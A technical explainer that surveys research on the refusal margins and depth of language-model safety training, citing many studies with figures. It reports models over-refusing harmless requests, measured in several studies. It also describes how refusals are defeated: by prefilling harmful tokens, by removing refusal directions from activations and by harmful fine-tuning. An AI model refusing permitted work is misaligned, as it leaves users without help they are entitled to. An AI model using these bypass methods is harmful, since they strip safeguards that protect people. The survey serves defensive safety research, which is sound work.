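An ordinary test would record only refusals in the first two rows, so it could not show how deep the training was. In normal use, the model with a wide margin and shallow training is much safer than the one with a thin margin and deep training. Depth matters most when something other than chance in sampling starts the model on a harmful response.

The overall failure rate can't separate the size of the margin from the depth of the training. A rate of 0.5% could come from a thin margin with deep training, or from a first-token gap of about 5 with no depth. A tester has to measure the first-token gap and separately check what the model does partway through a harmful reply.

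Lyu and colleagues provide a way to express both as margins. With the sign reversed to match the other gaps here, their measure at position $t$ is

$$m_t = \log p(r \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(h \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $r$ is a short refusal and $h$ a short harmful continuation. At the start of the reply, $m_t$ is an ordinary refusal margin. Later in a harmful reply, it shows whether the model would rather turn back or continue. A shallowly trained model has a positive value at the start and a negative one soon afterwards.

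The depth of safety training varies by degree across models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) found that chat models refused nearly all AdvBench requests at the start of a reply, but fewer than 10% once the reply contained 25 tokens of harmful text. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% at 100 tokens. A version of Gemma 2 9B with recovery training still refused 47% to 61% of requests at 500 tokens, depending on the test set, compared with 0% to 1.3% for the original.

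These studies report refusal rates at the start of the reply, not logit gaps, so they allow only a rough match between models and the four cases. Llama 3.1 8B is probably wide and shallow on many requests. It gave the same verdict in all 20 replies to almost three quarters of Larsen's requests, and it comes from one of the model families whose refusals collapsed in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Llama 2 looks thin and shallow on many requests, since varied sampling alone often produced harmful answers and about half of its replies were harmful once they contained a few harmful tokens. After recovery training, refusals of most requests seem to have become wide and deep, but 11.3% of requests still failed under varied sampling, which suggests that some margins stayed thin.

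Clear examples of a thin margin combined with deep safety training are harder to find. The best candidates are the 13.5% of requests in Larsen's study that got both refusals and partial answers but never a full answer. The labels don't show whether the model started to comply and then stopped, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Training on opening words can widen a model's margin while leaving its safety training shallow. If fine-tuning raises the first-token gap from 2 to 12 and changes nothing else, the chance of a compliant opening falls from 12% to 6 in a million, while the chance of continuing after one stays at 95%. This improves every ordinary safety score without making the model any better at stopping once it has started to comply.

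Lyu and colleagues found that training on ordinary refusals adds little depth. They further trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on the same safety data, using either complete refusals that began at the start of the reply or recovery training. When a reply already contained 25 harmful tokens, the model trained on complete refusals still produced harmful replies 75.3% of the time, compared with 3.8% after recovery training. Recovery training helped less when the harmful text appeared later in a reply, where the rate was 18.4%. The researchers didn't report the first-token gap, so the comparison doesn't show how much the margin widened.

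### Requests without a clear rule

A thin margin is weakest as evidence of shallow training when the right response is unclear. Conflicting training examples can thin the margin on copyright requests however deep the training is. If half of the examples for song lyrics refused outright and the other half quoted two lines before declining to continue, a model that learned both patterns perfectly would have a first-token gap near zero. It would also have learned to stop partway through an answer, which is what deep training is supposed to achieve.

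To test whether a thin margin implies shallow training, researchers could choose copyright requests and clearly harmful requests with equally small first-token gaps, start each reply with part of an unwanted answer, and measure how often the model still goes on to refuse. If thin margins always came from shallow training, the model should rarely refuse in either group. If unclear rules alone can make the margin thin, it might often refuse the copyright requests. The depth measurements by Qi and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations because they are averages over general collections of harmful requests.

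Hacking requests are a better test for shallow training because the rule is often clearer. Even there, a thin margin shows only that the model sometimes begins to comply, and a separate measurement is needed to find out whether it would then stop.

### Recognising harm in the middle of an answer

A model that continues a harmful answer may still represent it internally as harmful. Zhang and colleagues looked for this representation in conversations with harmless and harmful replies, reading the model's activations every 25 tokens over the first 500 tokens of each reply. They trained one set of linear classifiers on the activation at the latest token. For another set, they temporarily inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and used the activation at that marker.

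The classifiers that used the marker were more than 99.5% accurate in every model family tested, and clearly better than those that used the latest token. The two groups of replies also became easier to separate at the marker as the replies grew longer. So the models had information about the harm even when they were about to continue the harmful answer.

They could also act on it. In one version of the method, the software copies the conversation at regular intervals, inserts the marker into the copy, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the original reply. With most well-trained models, this restored refusals in more than 95% of cases at every length tested, without changing the weights. A version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model refused less often, but a classifier at the marker still detected nearly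 all of its harmful replies.

This is strong evidence that a shallowly trained model still has some internal sign of harm after its opening words. It is weaker evidence that the safety training is deeper than it appears. The marker puts the model back at the start of a reply, where refusal training had the most effect, so the method mostly reuses the first-token margin later in the conversation. Harm is also easier to recognise after several hundred tokens of harmful text than in a short request, because the dangerous content is already written out.

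### When the refusal disappears after the reasoning

Reasoning models generate a long stretch of text before their visible answer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked the refusal signal across this text. They trained a linear classifier on the final activations of 256 examples and used the classifier's estimated probability of refusal as the score at each token.

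In several models with weak safety records, the score rose as the model read and reasoned about a harmful request, then levelled off about as high as in well-trained models. It then fell sharply at the last few tokens, where a fixed marker closes the reasoning and the answer begins, a drop that Yin and colleagues call the refusal cliff. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no cliff, and in such models the score could rise toward the end.

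The researchers traced much of the drop to a small number of attention heads, the units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling 3% of the heads cut the rate of harmful answers below 10%. They also fine-tuned two models on the 700 training examples with the largest drops. On JailbreakBench, harmful answers fell from about 32% to 5% in one model and from 31% to 3% in the other, close to the results from the full set of 40,000 examples. This supports the view that the models could already recognise these requests as harmful, because they needed so little training to refuse them.

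However, the classifier may have learned to detect harmful topics rather than an intention to refuse, because its refusal examples came from AdvBench and its other examples from ordinary conversations. If so, the high score during the reasoning means that the model recognised harm, and the cliff is the point where that recognition stops affecting the output. The model may never have been close to refusing.

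This reading would also explain an apparent conflict with Weng and colleagues, who found that the push toward refusal words stayed weak until the visible answer began. A model can represent a request as harmful throughout its reasoning but become likely to write "Sorry" only when the answer begins, since refusal words are not useful before then.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to be safe in both their reasoning and their answers. A language model scored each reply on four points: whether the reasoning assessed the request's safety, whether the whole reply was free of harmful content, whether the answer agreed with the reasoning, and whether it offered something useful. The reward for agreement targets cases where a model recognises harm and then complies. The table compares versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on a benchmark that scores answers and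 reasoning separately.

| Training | Answer score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| None for safety | 71.8 | 24.6 |
| One overall safety reward | 98.8 | 27.3 |
| Four separate rewards | 98.9 | 77.9 |

With one overall reward, the model learned to give safe answers while its reasoning barely improved. A tester who looked only at the answers would judge the last two versions equally well trained. Removing the reward for agreement between reasoning and answer lowered the benchmark's combined score from 78.0 to 47.9.

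These scores are evidence that training can change behaviour well beyond the opening words. They don't measure how far the model's predictions diverge from the original model's at each token, or how often it would correct itself if its answer started to go wrong. A model could therefore reason well about safety and still produce an answer whose safety depends mostly on its opening words.

### Where to measure the margin in a reasoning model

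The first token of the visible answer is a better place to measure the gap than the first token of the reasoning, but the gap there still depends on the preceding reasoning. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to refusal 90% of the time, with a gap of 12 at the start of the answer, and to compliance 10% of the time, with a gap of −12. A tester who samples one reply will probably see a gap of 12 and conclude that the refusal is very firm, but the overall compliance rate of 10% corresponds to a gap of only 2.2.

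The tester should sample many chains of reasoning, convert each gap to a probability and average the probabilities. Averaging the gaps themselves doesn't solve this, because the average of 9.6 would imply compliance in about 7 of 100,000 replies. Most of the uncertainty then comes from variation in the reasoning, so the number of sampled replies matters more than how precisely the tester measures each gap.

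In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the decision easier to locate by having their models write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a line with the decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with reinforcement learning, and in one version the reward checked whether the decision line was correct.

When the trained model was compared with an untrained one that used the same format, the divergence between them was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. This training isn't shallow by the usual definition, because most of the change occurs after the first few tokens. But the change is still concentrated around the point where the outcome is decided, as Young's theory predicts.

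The decision line controlled the reply. When the researchers overwrote it, the reply became safer or less safe accordingly, and a forced refusal led to a safe reply every time, even before training. In a model like this, a tester can read the refusal margin from the scores for the two decisions. A gap measured at the first output token would have almost nothing to do with refusal, because that token only begins the assessment.

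The training also made the models refuse more harmless requests. With the version that checked only the decision line, the rate on a standard over-refusal test rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

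## How does the margin affect harmless requests?

If training added 2 to the logit gap of every request, which is equivalent to lowering the refusal threshold by 2, the model would refuse harmful requests more firmly. It would also start refusing harmless requests whose gaps had been between −2 and 0. To avoid these extra refusals, training has to raise the gap on harmful requests without raising it on harmless ones.

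### Moving a threshold and separating two groups

Suppose a model gives each request a score and refuses if the score is above a threshold $t$. The scores of harmless and harmful requests follow bell curves with means $\mu_N$ and $\mu_H$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The two error rates are then

$$\text{harmless refused} = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{t-\mu_N}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{harmful answered} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{t-\mu_H}{\sigma}\right)$$

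where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point $x$ standard deviations above its mean.

| Distance between means | Threshold | Harmless refused | Harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | Midpoint | 16% | 16% |
| 2 standard deviations | Mean of the harmless group | 50% | 2.3% |
| 4 standard deviations | Midpoint | 2.3% | 2.3% |

When the means for harmful and harmless requests are two standard deviations apart, a model that misses only 2.3% of harmful requests also refuses half of the harmless ones. When the means are four standard deviations apart, it can miss 2.3% of harmful requests while refusing only 2.3% of harmless ones.

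The calculation also works in reverse, so a tester can estimate the separation from two measured error rates:

$$d = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \text{harmless refused}) + \Phi^{-1}(1 - \text{harmful answered})$$

This gives 2 for each of the first two rows and 4 for the third. If a new training method lowers one error, raises the other and leaves $d$ unchanged, it has only moved the threshold. The estimate is rough, because real scores may not follow bell curves and $d$ is very sensitive to error rates near zero. It also assumes that the model either refuses or answers, so it doesn't cover safe completions, which give partial help.

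### A threshold that developers can adjust

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, let developers set the refusal threshold directly. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on replies that began with either a new refusal token or a new answer token, so the model learned to generate a token and then a matching reply. At run time, the software inserts the refusal token if its probability $p$ is greater than $T$, a threshold the developer sets, and the answer token otherwise.

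If the two tokens have nearly all the probability, this rule is the same as refusing when the logit gap between them is above $\ln\frac{T}{1-T}$. This threshold is zero when $T$ is 0.5 and −2.2 when $T$ is 0.1. The rule also removes chance from this step. With $T$ at 0.1, a request with $p = 0.15$ always gets the refusal token, whereas sampling would choose it 15% of the time.

The researchers tested the model on 1,000 requests that it should refuse and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Only one of the five categories of requests it should refuse concerns safety, and the others include incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. With ordinary sampling, the model wrongly refused 13.3% of the requests it should answer. Lowering $T$ to 0.1 raised correct refusals in every category, but it also raised wrongful refusals to 22.8%.

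The tradeoff was worse on XSTest, which contains 250 harmless requests, many with alarming words, and 200 harmful ones. When the software always inserted the answer token, refusals of harmless requests fell from 16.4% to 5.6%, but refusals of harmful ones fell from 90.5% to 63.5%. The formula above gives a separation of about 2.3 before the change and 1.9 after it, so inserting the token moved the threshold without better separating harmless requests from harmful ones.

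Better training data improved the separation. Jain and colleagues took a set of about 10,000 refusals and added about 1,000 helpful answers to harmless requests that resemble ones the model should refuse. Wrongful refusals fell from 32.9% to 13.3%, while the model still refused 99.5% of requests in the safety category.

Training with the token also made verdicts more consistent. All five replies sampled for a request had the same verdict for 87% of requests, compared with 81% without the token. The token did not fully determine the reply, since the judge labelled 29 of the 1,048 replies that began with the refusal token as answers. Ma and colleagues later used a similar idea when they trained their models to write a decision line.

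### Do over-refused requests lie near the boundary?

*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* plotted last-layer activations in two dimensions. Harmless requests that models tended to refuse often lay near the border between the harmful and harmless clusters. In a larger set of similar requests that models rarely refused, most lay close to the harmless cluster.

The researchers then used the activations to find more requests of this kind. They computed the direction from the average harmful request to the average over-refused one, and selected the candidates whose own direction from the harmful average was closest to it. Llama 2 7B refused 61.3% of the selected English requests, compared with 6.0% of the original pool. The selection made much less difference to models outside the Llama 2 family. For example, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 refused 8.8% of the selected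 requests and 5.2% of the original pool.

This is good evidence that activations can predict over-refusal in Llama 2. It is weaker evidence that nearness to the boundary causes over-refusal, because the selection score measures only direction, not distance. Several models had also already refused the requests used to define the direction, so the method may simply have found more requests like them.

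The researchers tested whether boundary cases make better training data by fine-tuning two models with direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred reply more likely relative to a rejected one. GPT-4o wrote the preferred replies, and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones. The table shows the share of harmless requests refused.

| Model and test | Before | Trained on random cases | Trained on boundary cases |
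|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, the study's own test | 32.6% | 32.3% | 31.8% |
| Llama 2, OR-Bench | 76.5% | 75.1% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5, the study's own test | 25.4% | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| Qwen2.5, OR-Bench | 52.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% |

Boundary cases worked better in all four comparisons, but they never lowered the refusal rate by more than three percentage points. The comparisons also covered only harmless requests, so the improvement may not reflect better separation of harmless requests from harmful ones. A small shift toward answering everything would have produced the same results.

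### How refusal training spreads to harmless requests

Models refuse some harmless requests even when their training data includes helpful answers to borderline requests. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (October 2026) traces part of this over-refusal to training on harmful requests. It tracks the refusal preference margin $m$, the gap described earlier between a complete refusal and a complete helpful answer.

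Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient from training the model to refuse harmful requests. For a harmless request $x$, let $g_{\text{ref}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ be the gradients that would teach the model to refuse it and to answer it. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the harmful requests then changes the margin on $x$ by about

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,(g_{\text{ref}} - g_{\text{help}}) \cdot \bar g$$

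If $\bar g$ overlaps more with $g_{\text{ref}}$ than with $g_{\text{help}}$, learning to refuse harmful requests also pushes the model toward refusing this harmless one. In three models, a condition that guarantees this push for small enough steps held for 70% to 84% of borderline requests. Predicted and actual changes in the margin correlated at only 0.24 to 0.37, so the overlap explains part of the change but not all of it.

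The uniform wording of refusals contributes to the overlap. Ten directions contained 78% of the gradients' total squared length for harmful requests paired with refusals, 57% for harmless requests paired with the same refusals, and 29% for harmless requests paired with helpful answers.

The researchers also measured how well a linear classifier could separate harmful from borderline requests at different layers of Llama 2 7B. Its AUC rose from 0.612 at layer 1 to 0.858 at layer 13, then fell to 0.678 at layer 29. If the classifier's scores followed bell curves, the two groups' means would be about 1.5 standard deviations apart at layer 13 and 0.65 at layer 29. The researchers suggest that this growing overlap makes the boundary harder to maintain. The overlap could also result from over-refusal, because late layers prepare the next words and the model often answers both groups with the same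 words.

The paper's training method, GOAL, addresses both problems. When the model trains on a borderline request, GOAL removes the part of the gradient that lies along the ten dominant refusal directions. A second term in the training objective pushes apart the final-layer activations of harmful and borderline requests. The training set had 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 borderline requests. The table compares GOAL with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

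| Model | Training | Harmless refused, OR-Bench-Hard | Unsafe replies, JailbreakBench | Unsafe replies, four other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 73.5% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | Ordinary | 34.0% | 4% | 2.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | GOAL | 23.0% | 4% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 7B | Original | 37.8% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 7B | Ordinary | 41.9% | 4% | 2.3% |
| Gemma 7B | GOAL | 29.9% | 3% | 1.2% |
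| Qwen3 8B | Original | 15.6% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | Ordinary | 14.0% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | GOAL | 13.9% | 2% | 0.5% |

GOAL lowered both kinds of error in Gemma, which is clear evidence of better separation. In Llama 2, unsafe replies on the four other sets rose from one to seven out of 516, so over-refusal probably fell partly because the model became less likely to refuse requests of any kind. Estimated separation still rose from 2.3 to 2.9, compared with 2.4 after ordinary fine-tuning, but the starting value of 2.3 depends on a single unsafe reply. Qwen3 over-refused much less to begin with, and GOAL barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning in this test.

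Giving harmful examples less weight was a poor alternative. Halving their weight in ordinary fine-tuning lowered Llama 2's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard from 34.0% to 31.4%, but raised unsafe replies on the four other sets from 2.1% to 12.2%.

Correctly labelled examples seem to account for most of the change in the refusal preference margin. On borderline requests, ordinary fine-tuning shifted the average margin by 0.24 to 0.31, from favouring refusal to favouring the helpful answer. Removing the refusal directions, without the term that separates activations, shifted it by only another 0.03 to 0.06.

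### Training on reasons instead of refusal statements

If uniform refusals make over-refusal worse, developers could remove the stock phrases from the training data. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split refusals into a statement, such as "I'm unable to assist with that request", and the reason that follows it. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples that contained the statement, the reason or both. A model trained only on reasons typically responds to a harmful request by explaining why the act is dangerous or illegal. The judge counts this reply as a refusal if it doesn't help with the request.

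| Model | Safety examples | Harmless refused | Harmful answered, AdvBench | Harmful answered, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Statement and reason | 60% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reason only | 35% | 2% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | Statement and reason | 48% | 1% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | Reason only | 24% | 4% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Statement and reason | 52% | 1% | 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Reason only | 32% | 0% | 3% |
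| Qwen2.5 7B | Statement and reason | 53% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reason only | 29% | 3% | 3% |

Training on reasons alone lowered false refusals by 20 to 25 percentage points. In the bell-curve model, moving the threshold far enough to produce Llama's drop would have raised harmful answers from 2% to about 8%. The actual rates were 2% and 6%, which suggests that Llama got somewhat better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. For Mistral, a threshold shift alone would give 4% to 5%, close to the actual 4% and 6%, so it may only have become more willing to answer. The evidence for better separation is clearer for Gemma and Qwen, whose rates of harmful answers hardly changed.

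The increases on MaliciousInstruct also depend on the judge. When GPT-5.1 judged the replies, the reason-only versions of Llama and Mistral answered 2% and 0% of these requests, while the versions trained on statements and reasons both answered 0%. On four other benchmarks that include disguised harmful requests, the two kinds of training gave almost the same average rates of harmful answers (20% and 21% for Llama, 15% and 16% for Mistral). Reason-only training therefore appears to reduce safety only slightly, but it could still raise the rate of harmful answers by a few percentage points for some models.

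More specific reasons lowered false refusals further. When each reason named the requested act, Llama refused 25% of harmless requests and Mistral 16%. With these reasons, Llama answered 4% to 5% of harmful requests and Mistral 6% to 8%, so some of the drop in false refusals may have come from a lower threshold for answering.

Kim and Kim also tested why the statements cause false refusals. Adding "Thank you for asking!" before every reason raised Llama's false refusals from 35% to 55%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. A fixed opening seems to make it easier for the model to link a whole style of reply to superficial features of the request.

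Another experiment added refusal statements only to training replies to requests that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless "shoot" requests, down from 88%. The rate changed by at most two percentage points for "drug", "kill" and "steal", but it fell by 18 points for "money", so the effect was not confined to the chosen word.

Models trained on statements and reasons also had more concentrated first-token probabilities than reason-only models, on both harmful requests and harmless ones that resembled them. This is consistent with stock refusals raising the first-token gap for both kinds of request. For a reason-only model, a gap computed from words such as "Sorry" would miss most refusals.

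## Which training methods widen the margin?

Ordinary refusal training adds less and less to the margin as refusals become more likely, and it can make a model refuse more harmless requests. Newer methods change the training examples, their order or the objective. Most studies of these methods measure how often a model refuses or how it scores replies. Few measure how far the model's activations can move before a refusal fails, and very few test random changes to the weights.

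### Training on easy examples first

For safety training, direct preference optimisation (DPO) pairs a safe reply $y^+$ with an unsafe reply $y^-$ to the same request. With $m_\theta(x) = \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x)$ as the gap between them, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,m_\theta(x) - m_{\text{ref}}(x)\,]\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the same gap in a frozen reference copy of the model and $\beta$ is a constant. If the safe reply is a refusal, $m_\theta$ is the refusal margin for complete replies, so DPO widens it directly. Unlike the penalty on near-ties between tokens, DPO also specifies which reply to favour.

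The gradient on each pair is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta[m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}}])$, so it shrinks as the gap grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, this factor falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.007 once the gap has grown by 50.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, reordered the pairs from easiest to hardest. They had the starting model answer each request and counted a pair as easy if the answer was closer in meaning to the safe reply than to the unsafe one. Training runs in three stages, one for each third of the pairs, and each stage adds its harder pairs gradually. After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference, which resets the factor to 0.5.

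The researchers started from versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B that no longer refused. On test pairs, the average gap grew to about 2.5 times the gap from standard DPO. However, the share of pairs for which the model ranked the safe reply higher rose by only one to three percentage points, to between 85% and 90%. The extra training therefore mostly widened the gap on pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

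The average rate of harmful replies on three other test sets still fell considerably, and both changes to the training contributed:

| Training | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 23.5% |
| Three stages with new references, random order within each | 19.1% |
| One stage, harder pairs admitted gradually | 13.9% |
| Three stages with new references, harder pairs admitted gradually | 9.9% |

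Kumar and colleagues also measured depth. For the token $y_t$ at position $t$ of an unsafe reply, they calculated how much less likely training had made it:

$$\delta(t) = \log p_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Between positions 20 and 100, the average was 3.3 after standard DPO, which makes a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 after staged training, which makes it about 8,100 times less likely. Qi and colleagues had deepened safety training with examples of recovering from a harmful start, but staged training used only ordinary pairs of replies.

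These figures probably overstate how reliably the models would stop partway through a harmful answer. When a reply already contained 20 tokens of harmful text, 45% of the finished replies were harmful after standard DPO and 23% after staged training. Staged training therefore roughly halved the rate, a much smaller improvement than a factor of 8,100 might suggest. Even when training makes one written reply very unlikely, the model can still produce the same harmful content in other words.

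The measured drawbacks were modest. Scores on MMLU fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points compared with standard DPO, and the models refused at most about 1% of the harmless requests in XSTest. The original versions of the three models already gave few harmful replies, and the method reduced them only slightly. The study is therefore better evidence that the method can create a margin than that it can widen an existing one. The researchers didn't test how far the models' activations or weights could move before refusals failed.

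The study also found a problem in the data that would narrow margins under any version of DPO. In one popular public dataset, 82.2% of the "preferred" replies were unsafe, because its labels show only which of two replies is safer. In another, 87.2% of the "rejected" replies were safe, because its labels reflect helpfulness. This second dataset ranked a refusal to reveal a senator's home address below a reply that began "Sure". Kumar and colleagues kept only 10,931 of 92,840 pairs and used them for both standard and staged training.

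### Separating requests that differ only in intent

DPO compares two replies to the same request, whereas *Safety for Whom?* adds pairs of harmful and harmless requests to the training data. The topic was political persuasion, where an assistant might need to refuse to write targeted propaganda but still answer factual questions about the same election.

The training uses self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own replies. Researchers instruct Qwen3 8B to refuse each harmful request, check that it did, then train it to give the same refusal without the instruction. About 20% of the requests didn't produce a usable refusal on the first attempt. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.2%, which kept difficult examples in the training data.

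The model trains on refusals to harmful requests with the usual loss, while a penalty on harmless requests keeps its predictions close to those of the original model.

Training on refusals alone raised the refusal rate for harmful political requests from 9.5% to 84.8% and reduced unsafe replies on three general test sets from 26.3% to 0.1%. But it also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests in XSTest from 2% to 74%. Under the bell-curve model from the previous section, the separation between harmful and harmless requests fell from about 2.7 to 2.3 standard deviations, so nearly all of the apparent safety gain came from a lower threshold for refusing.

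Adding the harmless halves of the pairs had a different effect. On 1,539 new pairs, the trained models refused as follows:

| Training data | Harmful halves refused | Harmless halves refused |
|---|---|---|
| Without harmless halves | 91.9% | 32.9% |
| With harmless halves | 87.7% | 4.2% |

By the same calculation, the separation was 1.8 before training and 2.9 after. This is good evidence that the model learned to distinguish the two kinds of request better, though the number of harmful requests it answered also rose by about half.

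In one comparison, replacing harmless replies from an outside dataset with the model's own lowered refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%, with a modest rise in unsafe replies. The researchers don't conclude that the source alone caused the change, because they had also checked one dataset more carefully than the other.

These results are refusal rates for one topic in one model. They show fewer mistakes on similar-looking requests, but a model could refuse a harmful request in this test and still have a small logit gap on it.

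### Varying the opening words

Kim and Kim found that stock refusal phrases increase over-refusal. These phrases may also make refusal easier to remove from a model's activations. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied this in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model.

The argument starts with the first token of a refusal. Let $w_v$ be the vector that the model uses to compute token $v$'s logit from the final activation $h$. Training on a refusal that begins with token $r$ pushes $h$ in the direction

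$$w_r - \sum_v p_v w_v$$

Every training example pushes the activations toward the same vector $w_{\text{I}}$ if all refusals begin with "I", but the examples push in more varied directions if refusals begin with many different words.

Labunets measured this variety with the stable rank. If $s_1 \geq s_2 \geq \dots$ are the strengths of a set of vectors along their main perpendicular directions, then

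$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots}{s_1^2}$$

The stable rank is 1 when all the vectors lie along one line and 4 when they have equal strength along four directions. For the first tokens of the training refusals, it equals one divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common token, so sixteen equally common first tokens give a stable rank of 16.

The model's internal refusal features had stable ranks of about 1 to 3 on the request sets Labunets tested, far below this maximum. The strongest direction therefore held at least about a third of their total squared length.

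To test the effect of varied openings, Labunets fine-tuned versions of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words across the refusals. Labunets compared the versions at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the time. More varied openings raised the stable rank of the refusal features, most clearly in the middle and late layers. They also meant that removing the refusal direction suppressed fewer refusals.

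A calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a refusal signal is 12 units long. If it lies along one direction, removing that direction leaves nothing. If it is spread equally over four perpendicular directions, each part is 6 units long, and removing one leaves $\sqrt{3 \times 6^2}$, or about 10.4 units.

This widens the activation margin against removing one direction. It may not help against removing several, which Labunets didn't test. The evidence comes from one small model that refused harmless questions. Removal had its largest effect during a narrow part of training, so the choice of checkpoint could matter. The main results don't cover over-refusal or general ability.

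Varied refusal openings could even make the output margin look thinner. If 16 openers equally share the probability that one opener used to have, the best refusal token's logit falls by $\ln 16$, or about 2.8, relative to the compliance tokens. A gap that compares only the best token on each list would shrink by the same amount, although the model would be just as likely to refuse. Adding up the probabilities of all 16 openers before computing the gap avoids this error.

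### Training against disturbed activations

Latent adversarial training targets the activation margin directly. During training, an optimiser searches for a disturbance $\delta$ that makes a refusal as unlikely as possible, and the model then learns to refuse despite it. In simplified form, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x \Bigl[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \leq \epsilon} -\log p_\theta\bigl(y_{\text{ref}} \mid h(x) + \delta\bigr)\Bigr]$$

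where $y_{\text{ref}}$ is the desired refusal and $\epsilon$ limits the length of the disturbance. If the model refused a request under every disturbance up to this length, its activation margin for that request would be at least $\epsilon$ at that layer. In practice, the optimiser can miss the worst disturbance, and the guarantee wouldn't cover requests outside the training set.

Researchers introduced latent adversarial training for language models in 2024. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) found that the method concentrated refusal in fewer directions, contrary to the study's hypothesis that it would spread refusal over more. The first two directions accounted for more of the variation in the refusal signal than in models given ordinary safety training or trained with disturbances added only to the input embeddings.

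The trained model withstood the removal of refusal directions taken from other models better than the comparison models did. But it became more vulnerable to removal of the direction computed from its own activations. A tester who used only directions from other models would miss this weakness and conclude that the training had made refusals firmer.

Removing a direction can also be a much larger change than the ones used in training. If an activation has 10 units along the refusal direction and training covered disturbances of up to 3 units, removing that direction changes the activation by more than three times the largest disturbance in training. The margin could therefore be wider for small disturbances even though removing one direction defeats refusal more easily. To test this, researchers would need to increase the disturbance gradually and record the size at which each refusal fails.

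Gu and colleagues used a related approach in their fine-tuning on fragile layers, and their refusals held up better under new disturbances. The full method takes a lot of compute because each training step includes a search for harmful disturbances. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the compute by training small changes to the activations instead of all the weights. This worked best when the changes covered several tokens at the end of the input and avoided the last layers. But the experiments used text classifiers, so they don't show whether this lighter version makes refusals firmer.

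Another 2024 method, circuit breakers, trains a model so that its activations during a harmful reply point away from where they originally pointed. This is meant to disrupt the reply even if the model has already begun it. There is little recent evidence on this method. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned models on ten harmful examples and included a baseline labelled "CB", probably circuit breakers. That baseline was 2 to 3 points less accurate on mathematics and science questions than ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that the method slightly reduces ability, but the result does not measure the width of the margin.

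### Keeping the margin during later fine-tuning

A wide margin may not last if customers can fine-tune the model on their own data. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples and measured the probability that a reply to a harmful request would open with one of 22 refusal phrases. That probability fell from 0.52–0.92, depending on the model, to 0.03–0.07.

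The researchers' method, SafeHold, adds two terms to the customer's training loss. Both use eight harmful requests that the company chooses in advance:

$$L = L_{\text{customer}} + 0.6 \cdot \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \text{KL}(p_i \,\|\, q_i) + L_{\text{refusal}}$$

Here $q_i$ is the original model's distribution over the first token of its reply to request $i$, and $p_i$ is the current model's. The KL term keeps $p_i$ close to $q_i$. The last term trains the model on every token of a complete refusal.

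With SafeHold, the probability of a refusal opening was between 0.34 and 0.77. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, it was 0.86 originally, 0.05 after unprotected fine-tuning and 0.59 with SafeHold. In log-odds against all other openings combined, these values are 1.8, −2.9 and 0.4. SafeHold therefore kept the average on the refusal side, but with a smaller first-token margin than the original model.

Protecting the first token alone was not enough. The next table gives the average share of malicious coding requests that the five models answered:

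| Protection during harmful fine-tuning | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| None | 95.1% |
| First-token predictions held steady | 71.9% |
| First-token predictions held steady, plus training on the refusal's first token | 61.7% |
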